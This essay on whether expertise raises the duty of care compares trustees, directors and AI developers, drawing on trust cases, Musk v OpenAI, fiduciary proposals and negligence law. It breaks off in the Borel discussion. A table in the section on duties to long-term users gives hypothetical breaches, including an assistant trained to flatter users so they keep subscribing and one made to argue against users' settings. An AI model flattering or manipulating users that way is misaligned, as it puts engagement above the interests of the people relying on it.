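Families often use a trust to hold a company that they want to go on running themselves. They can reduce the trustee's duty with an "anti-*Bartlett*" clause, which Conventus Law (2018) explains is meant to keep the trustee from interfering in the company and to relieve it of any duty to do so. In one Hong Kong case, a couple had set up a family trust with a subsidiary of DBS Bank as trustee. The wife made the investment decisions, and the trust lost 70 per cent of its net value in the 2008 financial crisis. The couple sued, and in 2018 Hong Kong's Court of Appeal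 upheld part of their claim despite the clause. Hugill & Ip's *Trust Focus Week* (2019) read this decision as a warning to professional trustees that such clauses do not make them "liability-free rubber-stampers". Later in 2019, Hong Kong's highest court reversed the decision and refused to read a residual duty of supervision into a document that had excluded one.

The leading English case on clauses that excuse a breach is *Armitage v Nurse* (1997). The Court of Appeal upheld a clause that protected the trustee from liability for anything short of actual fraud, including gross negligence. It held that a trust cannot exist without an irreducible core of obligations, but that this core consists of honesty and good faith, not skill and care. A bank with such a clause could leave all of the children's $400,000 in one company's bonds out of laziness and owe them nothing.

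Expertise can still count against a trustee who relies on an English exemption clause, because it affects what counts as honest. In *Walker v Stones*, a few years after *Armitage*, the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor acting as trustee may lose the clause's protection if he genuinely believed he was helping the beneficiaries but no reasonable solicitor-trustee could have believed it. The judges in *Barnsley v Noble* (2016) would not apply this reasoning to an honest and conscientious non-professional trustee who had acted without a particular provision of the trust deed in mind.

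American law is generally stricter about clauses that excuse trustees from liability. Under section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, no clause can excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests. A clause drafted by the trustee is invalid unless the trustee proves that it is fair and that the settlor was adequately informed of it. New York goes further for trusts made by will, voiding any clause that excuses a failure to use reasonable care. Federal pension law is the strictest. It voids clauses that relieve a plan's managers of their duties, though it lets them insure against liability. British law has a similar ban for pension investments.

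Critics of the clauses object most strongly when the trustee is paid. They argue that a professional who charges for skill should not be able to disclaim responsibility for using it. The settlor may never have understood the clause, which is often standard wording in the trustee's own form, and the beneficiaries had no say in it. Lord Justice Millett, who gave the judgment in *Armitage*, acknowledged a widespread feeling that the clauses had gone too far in protecting paid professionals, but he thought any change was a matter for Parliament.

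Defenders of exemption clauses argue that a settlor is making a gift and may decide what protection comes with it, just as he may decide how much to give. They add that some trusts hold assets, such as a risky family business, that no cautious trustee would take on without protection from liability. If professionals could not limit their liability, they might refuse these trusts, charge more, or invest timidly. In 2003 the Law Commission of England and Wales provisionally proposed to stop professional trustees excluding liability for negligence. After hearing objections of this kind, it recommended only a rule of practice in 2006, under which a paid trustee should make sure that the settlor understands the clause before signing.

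That compromise answers the complaint about ignorance better than the complaint about beneficiaries, who are no better informed than before. It also leaves the special-skills rule weakest against the trustees it seems designed for. Langbein observes that professionals drafted their way out of another rule, the old ban on delegation, and left it as a trap for people with bad lawyers or none. Similarly, a bank can use a standard form that limits its liability, while an aunt who was once a credit analyst agrees to serve under her brother's homemade trust and owes the full duty.

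American pensions suggest that banning clauses that excuse trustees from liability need not drive professionals away. By 1994, when Langbein wrote, pension law required about $1.5 trillion in plan assets to be held in trust, and professional managers competed for the work without such clauses. But they had insurance, and employers who could pay for it. A small family trust has less to offer, so the defenders' warning that trustees would charge more or refuse the work may be more accurate there.

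## Why should greater skill bring a stricter duty?

Most versions of the rule require the aunt who was once a credit analyst to use her training, though she made no bargain about it. The duty therefore seems to rest on more than a bargain, even though a settlor can waive a bank's duty of skill. Four arguments, based on reliance, payment, capacity and cost, could justify the rule. They cover different trustees and would protect different people from an AI developer's mistakes.

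### Reliance and payment

According to the reliance argument, a trustee that claims skill leads the parents to choose it and to give up other ways of protecting the money, such as naming someone else. Anyone who leads people to give up protection should provide what he led them to expect, so the trustee must perform at the level it claimed. This explains why the neighbour must show the skill he boasted of, but only if the parents relied on his boast.

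The parents rely on the trustee's claim to special skill, but the children may never have heard it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), offers a basis for the duty that does not depend on that claim. A blog post, *The Vulnerability Principle*, quotes his central principle that people acquire special responsibilities towards others to the extent that those others depend on their choices. Another post, *Promises and Contracts*, explains that for Goodin even a promise binds because the other person comes to depend on it, and not simply because someone chose to make it. On this view, the trustee owes the children skill because their schooling depends on what the trustee does.

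Payment is a simpler reason for the stricter duty. A bank that charges for managing money is selling skill, and a seller should deliver what the buyer paid for. How far this argument reaches depends on what the fee was for. An uncle who serves as trustee and takes a few hundred dollars for his trouble has not sold an analyst's judgment. A fee also makes the duty fairer to the trustee, because it can cover research staff and insurance.

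Neither argument applies to the aunt, who claimed no special skill and charged no fee. If reliance were the only justification, the rule would look like Utah's, which requires trustees to use special skills only if those skills won them the appointment.

### Capacity and cost

The capacity argument does cover the aunt. Its premises are:

1. The children will lose a lot of money if the trustee keeps the bonds.
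2. Responsibility for preventing a harm should fall on people according to their ability to prevent it.
3. The aunt can see the danger in the footnote, and the uncle can't.

So the aunt has a responsibility that the uncle lacks. The second premise is the capacity principle. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller finds this principle ambiguous. The usual example is a child drowning near a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest duty to help. Miller thinks the principle fails to separate how effective a rescuer would be from how much the rescue would burden him. If the strongest swimmer is terrified, and someone slightly weaker is not, it is unclear who should go.

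In *The Capacity to Aid*, Ballivian (2019) replies that the burden of a rescue is separate from the capacity to perform it, and that fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it makes the rescue more likely to fail. Suppose two people could reach the child equally well, but one is wearing work clothes that the sea will ruin. Ballivian thinks their obligations are equally strong.

The disagreement hardly matters for a trustee. The aunt's training makes her more likely to spot the problem and lets her do it in an hour, whereas the uncle would need a course in finance. For an AI developer, being better able to prevent a harm can fail to make prevention less burdensome. The company best able to prevent a harm may be able to do so only by withholding a model that cost it billions of dollars.

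The cost argument puts the duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. It comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident law to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that the party best placed to compare those two costs and act on the result should pay for an accident, regardless of how much care it took. Using this test to support a duty of care therefore takes an extra step, but it suits the trust case well because the aunt can check the bonds far more cheaply than the children can and has the power to sell them.

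Leif Wenar (2007) similarly argues in *Responsibility and Severe Poverty* that, in everyday morality, responsibility for averting a serious threat belongs to whoever can do so most easily, unless it would burden that person excessively. For example, drivers must avoid the car in front because watching the road ahead is easier than constantly checking the mirror. The law assigns this responsibility to trailing drivers as a class, without working out who could most easily have prevented each crash, because simple public rules help people coordinate. That is also a reason to hold all professional trustees to the standard of a competent professional, as New York does, without measuring the talents of each bank's staff.

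### Users and bystanders

Paying users are in the position closest to that of the parents who hired the bank. They pay the developer, and they can't inspect its training data or safety tests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that reliance grows as people share personal information with an assistant and return to it over months. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user, and Lange treats this design as an implied undertaking by the developer. The developer also keeps control, since it can change the assistant's behaviour at any time.

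These arguments support only a limited duty of expert care. A subscriber who wants help with spreadsheets pays for the developer's skill at making a useful product. It is less clear that the fee also buys skill at finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A customer who chose the developer for its safety claims would be relying on that skill too, but many customers probably choose on price or quality. People who use a free version pay no fee, though they may still rely on the product. If the duty rests on a bargain, the developer can try to limit it in the terms of service, much as a bank acting as trustee limits its duty in the trust deed.

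Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient who has never used AI dies because the hospital can't open her records. She neither chose the developer nor paid it. Lange's account does not cover her, because it concerns what a developer owes to individual users. Goodin's might, since he thinks people owe duties to anyone vulnerable to their choices, including those they have promised nothing. Otherwise her claim must rest on the developer's ability to prevent the harm, the cost of preventing it, or the developer's part in creating the risk.

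The cost argument is easiest to apply when a harm comes from a user's honest mistake. Suppose ten million people use an assistant that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a common medicine. If each spent ten minutes a year checking doses, that would take about 1.7 million hours, worth some $33 million at $20 an hour. The developer should correct the fault if it can do so for $5 million. Segal (2026) similarly argues that courts focus too much on the people who use AI systems and should look more to whoever controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring, because that organization can see risks across a whole population. The article's examples are medical AI, self-driving cars and credit scoring.

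Deliberate misuse is a harder case. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that users can refrain from malice with almost no effort, while a designer who tries to stop them faces an opponent who adapts. That makes the criminal the cheapest avoider, but it doesn't help the patient, because the criminal has no intention of avoiding the harm. Wenar's account handles this better. If a man on a bench calmly watches a child drown, a passer-by who is further away has to help, just as if the man were not there. When the person who could most easily prevent a harm refuses, responsibility moves to whoever could prevent it next most easily. That might be the developer, or the hospital if better security would cost less than safeguards on the model.

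Creating the risk is a more direct reason to start with the developer. Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, imagines people trapped in a burning building. The onlookers expect a trained fireman to go in first, but they also think that whoever started the fire has a special responsibility. If that person is in a wheelchair, the one who caused the harm is not the one best able to remedy it. A frontier developer is more likely to be both, like an engineer who installed the building's faulty heating and is also trained to put out fires. The comparison is imperfect because the hospital attack also needed a criminal, but the developer made the tool he used.

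Williams argues that capacity alone is too weak a basis for holding companies responsible, and that their part in causing the harm should count too. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, similarly objects that Miller's theory of what states owe each other could let a state that caused suffering escape any duty to remedy it.

### Objections from fairness

The classic argument for holding everyone to one standard comes from the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would "chance it". It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his judgment and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges refused to measure care by each person's own judgment, because liability would then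 vary as much as the length of people's feet. If the law does not lower the standard for people with poor judgment, it may seem unfair to raise it for people with greater skill.

Holding Menlove to a lower standard would have left his neighbour with less protection than other people's neighbours had, but holding an expert to a higher standard reduces nobody's protection. Expertise is also often easier to prove than honest stupidity, because experts have qualifications, reports and test results.

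The objection still has some force when we compare people harmed by different developers. If each company is held only to its own level of skill, someone harmed by a less competent company has a weaker claim than someone harmed by a more competent one. But this is a reason to require expert care from every company that trains such models, not to lower the standard for the best ones. American pension law similarly requires knowledgeable care even from amateur managers.

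A second complaint is that the rule penalizes expertise. The aunt spent years learning to read accounts, and because of that she can lose a lawsuit her less diligent brother would win. Williams notices a similar unfairness in the capacity principle, under which a person who saved his money must help and one who wasted it need not, even if the second helped cause the problem. Wenar also accepts that it can be unfair to keep turning to the most able, as a fire service would if it sent its best firefighters to every fire.

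The aunt can fairly be held to a stricter duty partly because she could have refused the job or asked her brother to lower the standard in the trust's terms. A developer also chose its business, and it earns money from its expertise in a way that she does not. Using knowledge one already has usually takes little effort, although acting on it can be expensive if it means delaying a product. The stricter duty is harder to justify when a developer pays for extra safety research and takes on duties as a result that a careless rival avoids. One remedy is to set a minimum standard of care for all frontier developers, so that neglecting research does not exempt them from it. Companies might still have an incentive to learn less.

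The capacity principle also seems to have no natural limit. A retired analyst who lives next door to the children could read the footnote just as well as their aunt could. A university researcher might be able to find a flaw in a model that its developer missed. If ability alone creates a duty, both seem to owe one, and so does almost anyone with time and talent. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (White, 2017) describes the common intuition that morality would ask too much if it required people to help the worse off whenever they could. Williams reports Miller's worry that when everyone is responsible, nobody feels compelled to act.

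Wenar accepts that the demands have no outer limit in principle, but he relies on roles and the exception for excessive burdens to keep them reasonable in practice. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* sets a firmer limit by grounding the duty to rescue strangers in a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. This would free the university researcher from the duty, but also the developer, who never meets the patient in the hospital.

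A better answer is that accepting a trust or releasing a model determines who owes the duty, and skill then affects how much that person must do. A retired financial analyst who lives next door to a trust's child beneficiaries has not taken charge of their money, and an outside researcher able to find flaws in a model did not release it, so their ability creates no special duty. They would owe a duty only if something more were true, such as the researcher finding a flaw by chance when a short email would warn the company.

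### More care, or the same care with better knowledge

The trust rule left open whether the aunt owes more care than the uncle or the same care with better knowledge. Learned Hand's test shows how the same care can require more of a better-informed developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and reduces the risk of an accident that would cost $1 billion. One developer has good reason to think the safeguard would cut the probability of the accident by 1 in 10,000, which makes it worth $100,000. Another has tested the model and knows that the cut would be 1 in 100, which makes it worth $10 million. Under the same test, only the second developer must add the safeguard.

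A duty that is stricter in itself would require more even from someone with the same information. It might require a developer to buy any safeguard that costs up to three times the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the probability of a $1 billion loss by 1 in 2,000, preventing an expected loss of $500,000. Ordinary care would let the developer skip the safeguard, but the stricter duty would require the developer to buy it.

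The distinction matters because the two duties need different justifications. Expecting experts to apply the same care as everyone else to their better knowledge assumes only that people may not ignore what they know when others, whether customers or bystanders, are at risk. This approach also weakens the complaints about equality and taxation, since experts and amateurs follow the same rule. Skill fits this account too, because it can make precautions less burdensome as well as dangers easier to see.

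This approach can't explain the neighbour's liability, which has to rest on reliance because he knows no more than the uncle. It also doesn't directly penalise a developer that knows little because it never tested its model. A reasonable person who builds something powerful and unfamiliar would look for dangers before releasing it, so ordinary care already requires some testing, but it is harder to say how much.

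The extra margin needs a reason beyond knowledge. A developer can supply one by promising its customers that it will take more care than the law requires. For bystanders, the best candidate is that the risk is one-sided. Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) describes an approach to accident law that compares the risks the two sides impose on each other. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but the patient in the hospital poses no comparable danger to an AI company. When the company saves $1 million by leaving out the safeguard, it keeps the savings and she bears the risk. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises Hand's test, which allows a company to impose any risk that would cost more to prevent than the harm it is expected to cause.

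One-sided risk is a good reason to require the extra margin, and perhaps to make the company pay for the harm however careful it was. But this reason doesn't depend on expertise, because a less skilled company that released an equally dangerous model would owe the patient the same margin.

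## Is an AI developer a trustee, or any other kind of fiduciary?

An AI developer is not a trustee under the ordinary legal test. Someone who creates a trust must intend to do so, set property aside for it, and identify the people who will benefit or, for a charitable trust, a charitable purpose. The parents who left $400,000 to the bank did all three. Nobody does anything similar when a company trains a model. The company's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The company paid for them, and it may license, sell or delete them for its own profit. Users buy access to the model but do not own any of the weights.

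The special-skills rule governs how a trustee looks after other people's property, so it doesn't apply to a company's own model weights, however expert the company is. Judges can impose a "constructive trust" on someone who never agreed to be a trustee, but they do this to make him hand over property he shouldn't have, such as stolen money. He doesn't become a long-term manager with a duty of skill.

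A developer could still become a trustee of money that somebody gave it on particular terms. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI tested this possibility. A developer could also owe fiduciary duties without holding anyone's property, as a lawyer does.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed, according to the judge's account in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its work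 open source, and that Altman and Brockman had broken both terms.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first held that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. A charitable trust benefits the public, so there is usually no individual beneficiary to enforce it, and that job falls mainly to the state's attorney general. She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts and on a California case in which a donor sued over a university chair that UCLA had failed to fill with a qualified person. OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through charitable funds, which legally owned it once he had paid it in. She replied that accepting this argument would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

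According to Fortune (2025), the whole case depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. In March 2025, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she called the question "a toss-up" (quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she left it for trial. OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported what it was already doing. She answered that a donor's purpose can match the charity's own, since a gift to a research hospital for medical research still creates a trust.

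The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026 without settling this question. After two hours, the jury found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, which made his claims too late (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The nine jurors were unanimous but only advisory, and the judge adopted their finding as her own (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*), saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind the for-profit structure, and that the judge also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

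Under the verdict form, the jurors had to decide first whether the claims were late and stop there if they were, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. So no one decided whether there was a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. By mid-August Musk had asked for an early final judgment so that he could appeal, but the judge had not ruled. She had also appointed a mediator, and competition claims between the two sides were still pending.

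For other AI developers, the January order matters more than the verdict. One federal trial judge, applying California law, took the view that a developer that accepts money for a specific charitable purpose may have to answer to the donor for keeping to it. This is very different from a duty of expert care towards the public. Such a trust would bind the developer to the donor's terms, and Musk's terms concerned who profited from the work and who could see it. The developer would have to use its research skill to carry out those terms. If they required open publication, it could even face pressure to release a model that its own experts thought dangerous, unless it persuaded a court to relax them.

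### Duties to long-term users

Lange accepts that a developer fits none of the established fiduciary categories, such as trustee or agent. But judges sometimes find that someone has become a fiduciary because of how a relationship has actually worked. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, list facts that can lead to this finding: the person builds up trust, claims to be an expert, gives advice that the other relies on, and has the other's complete confidence. A claim to expertise therefore helps to make someone a fiduciary, whereas in trust law it affects how much skill an existing trustee must show.

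Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant every evening for a year about her divorce. Her case would meet Lange's three conditions:

- The developer has discretionary control over things that matter to her welfare, because it can change the assistant's memory or manner overnight.
- She is vulnerable to those choices, because she can't inspect the training data or the company's tests.
- She has come to rely on the developer over time, because she has put a year of personal history into its product.

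Lange doesn't think these conditions are enough. An employer has a great deal of control over its workers' lives but isn't their fiduciary. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and she must reasonably rely on that. He finds this undertaking in the product's attentive manner. Its strength depends on what the system is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long the company expects people to keep using it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can qualify too, if someone has used it for months and adjusted it to her own needs.

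A company that meets the threshold owes four duties. Lange applies all four to both companion apps and spreadsheet assistants, but they require more of a companion app.

| Duty | What the developer must do | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Avoid putting its own interests above the user's | Training the assistant to flatter people because flattery keeps them subscribed |
| Care | Make competent, informed decisions, and get the knowledge it needs to make them | Never checking whether months of conversation feed some users' delusions |
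| Good faith | Use its power only for purposes that users signed up for | Making the assistant argue with users, against their own settings, because the company thinks it is good for them |
| Candour | Tell users the important facts, including later changes | Altering a companion's personality without notice |

Of Lange's duties, only the duty of care resembles the special-skills rule, and it is more demanding. The aunt who was once a credit analyst has to use the skill she has, but Lange's developer also has to acquire skill. A developer that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't look is in breach even if nobody could have prevented the harm. This is closer to American pension law, which doesn't excuse managers for being unfamiliar with investments. Lange expects companies to object that monitoring costs too much, so he wants outsiders with no commercial tie to the company to check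 that claim. They would see its training data and cost figures and could publish their findings.

Lange also considers a developer that designs its system so that it can't see harmful patterns and cites users' privacy as the reason. He thinks privacy legitimately limits what care requires if it is the real reason, but that the developer is evading its duty if its real purpose is to avoid knowing about the patterns. Motives are hard to prove, although he hopes that written protocols would help.

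The weakest step in the argument is the undertaking. A hotel's advertisements also express concern for the guest's comfort, but nobody thinks this makes the hotel a fiduciary, and judges are generally slow to find fiduciary duties in ordinary commercial dealings. A developer's terms of service will probably also deny a fiduciary relationship. Lange replies that fiduciary law often holds people to an undertaking even when their contract disclaims it. That reply is more persuasive for the woman discussing her divorce with a product built for emotional support than for someone who uses a general assistant to plan meals, even if both have used their products for a year.

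Lange's argument covers products that a company hosts and can keep changing, so it doesn't necessarily cover models that people download and run themselves. He offers it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits. In his account, companies owe the duties to individual users, and he leaves open what happens when two users' interests conflict.

Lange considers the public mainly through an exception that lets a developer change an assistant without its users' agreement if the change prevents abuse or protects other people. This permits the developer to protect someone like the hospital patient but does not require it to. She would need another basis for any legal claim, most obviously negligence.

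### Information fiduciaries

Lange's argument is a narrower version of an older one. In 2016 the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, that online companies that collect personal data should owe fiduciary duties to their users. The law forbids doctors and lawyers to use people's secrets against the people who confided in them. Balkin argued that users depend on online companies in a similar way, because they can't see what happens to their data and the companies encourage them to trust that it will be safe.

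Balkin thought these companies should owe users less than a doctor owes patients, because users expect them to make money from data, but that they should not invite people's trust and then betray it. He also had a constitutional reason for comparing them to professionals. Companies may claim that American free-speech law protects what they do with information, and Balkin pointed out that nobody thinks a lawyer has a free-speech right to sell a client's confidences.

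Applied to AI, this duty would cover what people tell an assistant. For example, it would stop a developer from using the woman's account of her divorce to sell her an expensive loan at a bad moment. It has little bearing on what a criminal can do with a model, because the duty comes from receiving the user's information, not from understanding the product's dangers.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen rejected the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Doctors don't usually lose money when their patients recover, but a company that lives on targeted advertising earns more by holding people's attention and using their data in ways they might not choose. Khan and Pozen argued that a real duty of loyalty to users would conflict with that business model and with the duties that the company's directors owe to its stockholders.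 They doubted that anyone could enforce loyalty to billions of users who want different things. They also feared that a reassuring label would replace stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it as they obey pollution rules, whatever stockholders preferred. He also saw no reason why fiduciary duties and competition law couldn't work together. His answer resolves the supposed conflict between duties, but it is a weaker response to concerns about the business model. A legislature that imposed a real duty of loyalty would have to accept that some profitable products would disappear, and companies would press it to weaken the duty instead.

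Lange avoids part of the dispute by leaving out digital platforms in general, and he presents the duties he proposes as an addition to regulation, not a replacement for it. But the conflict of interest also arises with AI. Fiduciary law would require a developer to remove a conflict if it can, to insulate its decisions from the conflict if it can't, and to stop the activity if neither is possible. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from her advice. The conflict may be harder to fix in a commercial assistant, because its developer may train the model itself on signals that also measure how much people use it. Lange suggests separating the staff who answer for usage figures from the staff who design the assistant, but he admits that this will work only if engineers can separate the training signals from the usage signals.

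Of these proposals, Benthall and Shekman's (2023) has the most direct link to prudence in trust law. It is a guide for designers at organisations that already owe fiduciary duties, such as a bank that gives automated investment advice, and it takes no position on which companies the law should treat as fiduciaries. Benthall and Shekman treat the prudent investor rule as a specialised form of the duty of care, and they think it works because it points trustees to portfolio theory, an expert body of knowledge about managing risk. For AI assistants, they could offer only suggestions from earlier writers. The suggestions about care were to give clear notice of possible conflicts of interest and to ask users for enough input. Neither involves testing what a model could do to people outside the conversation.

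### Directors and what they know

Even if an AI developer owes the public no fiduciary duty, its directors are fiduciaries. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware director owes care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. The business judgment rule makes the duty of care light in practice. A court presumes that directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it will not second-guess them unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption. To show a lack of care, the plaintiff must prove gross negligence, and the company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages even for that.

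Under trust law, the aunt is liable if she only skim-reads the accounts behind the children's bonds, but as a company director she would normally pay nothing for skim-reading a report.

Expertise did count against a director in *In re Emerging Communications*, a 2004 Delaware case. Jeffrey Prosser, who controlled a telephone business in the US Virgin Islands, bought out the other stockholders at $10.25 a share. The court later put the fair value at $38.05. The director, Salvatore Muoio, ran an investment firm and knew the telecoms industry well. He voted for the deal even though he thought the price was at the low end of what was fair and had told a fellow director that they might be able to get $20.

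An investment bank had advised that the price was fair, and Delaware law usually lets directors rely on such advice. The judge would not let Muoio rely on it, because Muoio knew at least as much about the industry as the bank did. The judge held Muoio personally liable, along with Prosser and a director who was Prosser's lawyer, but did not hold other directors liable who had approved the deal without such expertise.

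The company's charter excused carelessness, so the judge could make Muoio pay only for disloyalty or bad faith, and he did not hold that expert directors owe more care. He treated Muoio's expertise as evidence that Muoio must have known the price was unfair. He thought Muoio had either wanted to please Prosser, with whom he hoped to do business, or consciously ignored his duty. In 2009, in a case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the same court said that directors do not face a higher standard in overseeing a company simply because they are experts. English company law, by contrast, lets a director's own expertise raise the standard.

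Suppose a machine-learning researcher on a developer's board privately believes that a new model is dangerous but votes to release it to please the chief executive. Her position would be something like Muoio's, and her expertise would make it harder to claim that she had trusted the company's safety team. But Muoio had harmed the stockholders, to whom he owed his duties. The hospital patient couldn't sue the researcher on this basis. The stockholders might, if the release cost the company money, but any damages would normally go to the company.

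OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Under the Delaware statute, however, directors owe no duty to outsiders based on the outsiders' interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing.

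### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the operating company, have the clearest duty to a public purpose of anyone at OpenAI. They owe their duties to the charity and its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce those duties. When they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they required the operating company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation also has a safety committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the agreement.

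American courts have mostly held charity directors to the corporate standard of care, which is more lenient than the strict standard for trustees. The leading case, from 1974, concerned the board of Sibley Hospital in Washington, whose members were called trustees. They had left large sums of the hospital's money earning little or no interest, some of it in banks with which several of them had connections. The judge applied the corporate standard despite their title, because running a large charity is much like running a company. On that approach, Kolter's expertise would matter much as Muoio's did. It could help to show that he had knowingly ignored a danger, but it would probably not make him liable for an honest mistake.

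Anthropic does have trustees in the legal sense. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said it wanted trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The arrangement is probably the industry's closest match to the special-skills rule, because it is an actual trust whose founders chose the trustees partly for their expertise.

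The match is only partial. The trust property is the shares, not the models, so a trustee who is an expert in AI safety would use that expertise mainly to choose directors and judge their work. The trust is also a "purpose trust", which exists to further an aim and has no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense. Its aim is the company's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets the terms of a trust excuse trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct. If Anthropic's lawyers used that freedom, the trustees' expertise would rarely increase their liability.

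John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who wrote about the trust's design in 2023, explained that Anthropic can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's purpose refers to humanity, but a person injured by one of Anthropic's models could not use the trust to sue the trustees for electing a careless board.

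## Does negligence law already hold AI developers to what they know?

In general, negligence law does hold AI developers to what they know. Anyone who knows more about a danger than most people must act on that knowledge, and the law protects strangers as well as clients. The hospital patient had no trust or contract with the developer whose model the criminal used, but her family could still ask a jury to consider the developer's own test results as evidence against it. Courts have said very little about how this rule applies to frontier models, because the suits that might test it are new and the best known ended in a settlement.

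### A truck driver's knowledge

*Dakter v. Cavallino*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2015, is a useful guide to the rule because the two sides were strangers. In 2008 Ronald Dakter was turning left at a wet junction when his car collided with a 65-foot truck driven by Dale Cavallino, who had 31 years' experience. A retired instructor testified that a truck with an empty trailer, like Cavallino's, needs longer to stop, and that truck drivers learn to cut their speed by a third on wet roads. Cavallino had not slowed down that much. His expert replied that driving so slowly can be dangerous because other drivers don't expect it. The jury put 65 per cent of the fault on Cavallino and valued Dakter's losses at about $1.1 million.

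The trial judge had told the jury to compare Cavallino with a reasonable truck driver who had the knowledge that licensed truck drivers have. Cavallino objected that everyone on the road owes the same ordinary care, whatever their experience. He also argued that only highly specialised professionals, serving the person they injure, answer for special skill. The Wisconsin justices rejected both arguments. They relied on two principles that the lawyers had at times confused:

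- Under the superior knowledge rule, a person must use the special knowledge or skill that he actually has.
- Under the profession or trade principle, a person doing skilled work must show the knowledge and skill of a reasonable member of that trade.

The two principles can apply together. A truck driver must be as competent as other truck drivers, and if he knows more than they do, he must use that extra knowledge. Likewise, an AI company would have to be at least as competent as others in its industry and use whatever else it has learned in its own laboratory.

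The justices insisted that neither principle raises the standard of care, which is always what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, including what the defendant knows. They quoted a leading torts textbook's view that a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses the special knowledge he has, but not that he must meet a higher standard.

Jurors probably don't always notice the difference. The lower court worried that some of them might have taken the instruction to mean that truck drivers owe more care than other people. The American Law Institute's Reporters, who drafted the current version of the rule, concede that it is hard to write an instruction that keeps the two ideas separate.

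Cavallino's knowledge was also unusually easy to establish. Federal regulations list twenty subjects that a commercial driver must know, including speed management and extreme driving conditions, and he had passed the licensing tests. AI engineers have no such licence. Jurors would have to rely on expert witnesses to work out what a competent developer knows, and on internal documents to work out what a particular developer knew.

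### Manufacturers as experts

Courts hold manufacturers to a stricter rule about knowledge. The leading statement is in the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel breathed asbestos dust while installing industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969, mostly in Texas. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis in 1969 and removed a lung in 1970, and he died before trial.

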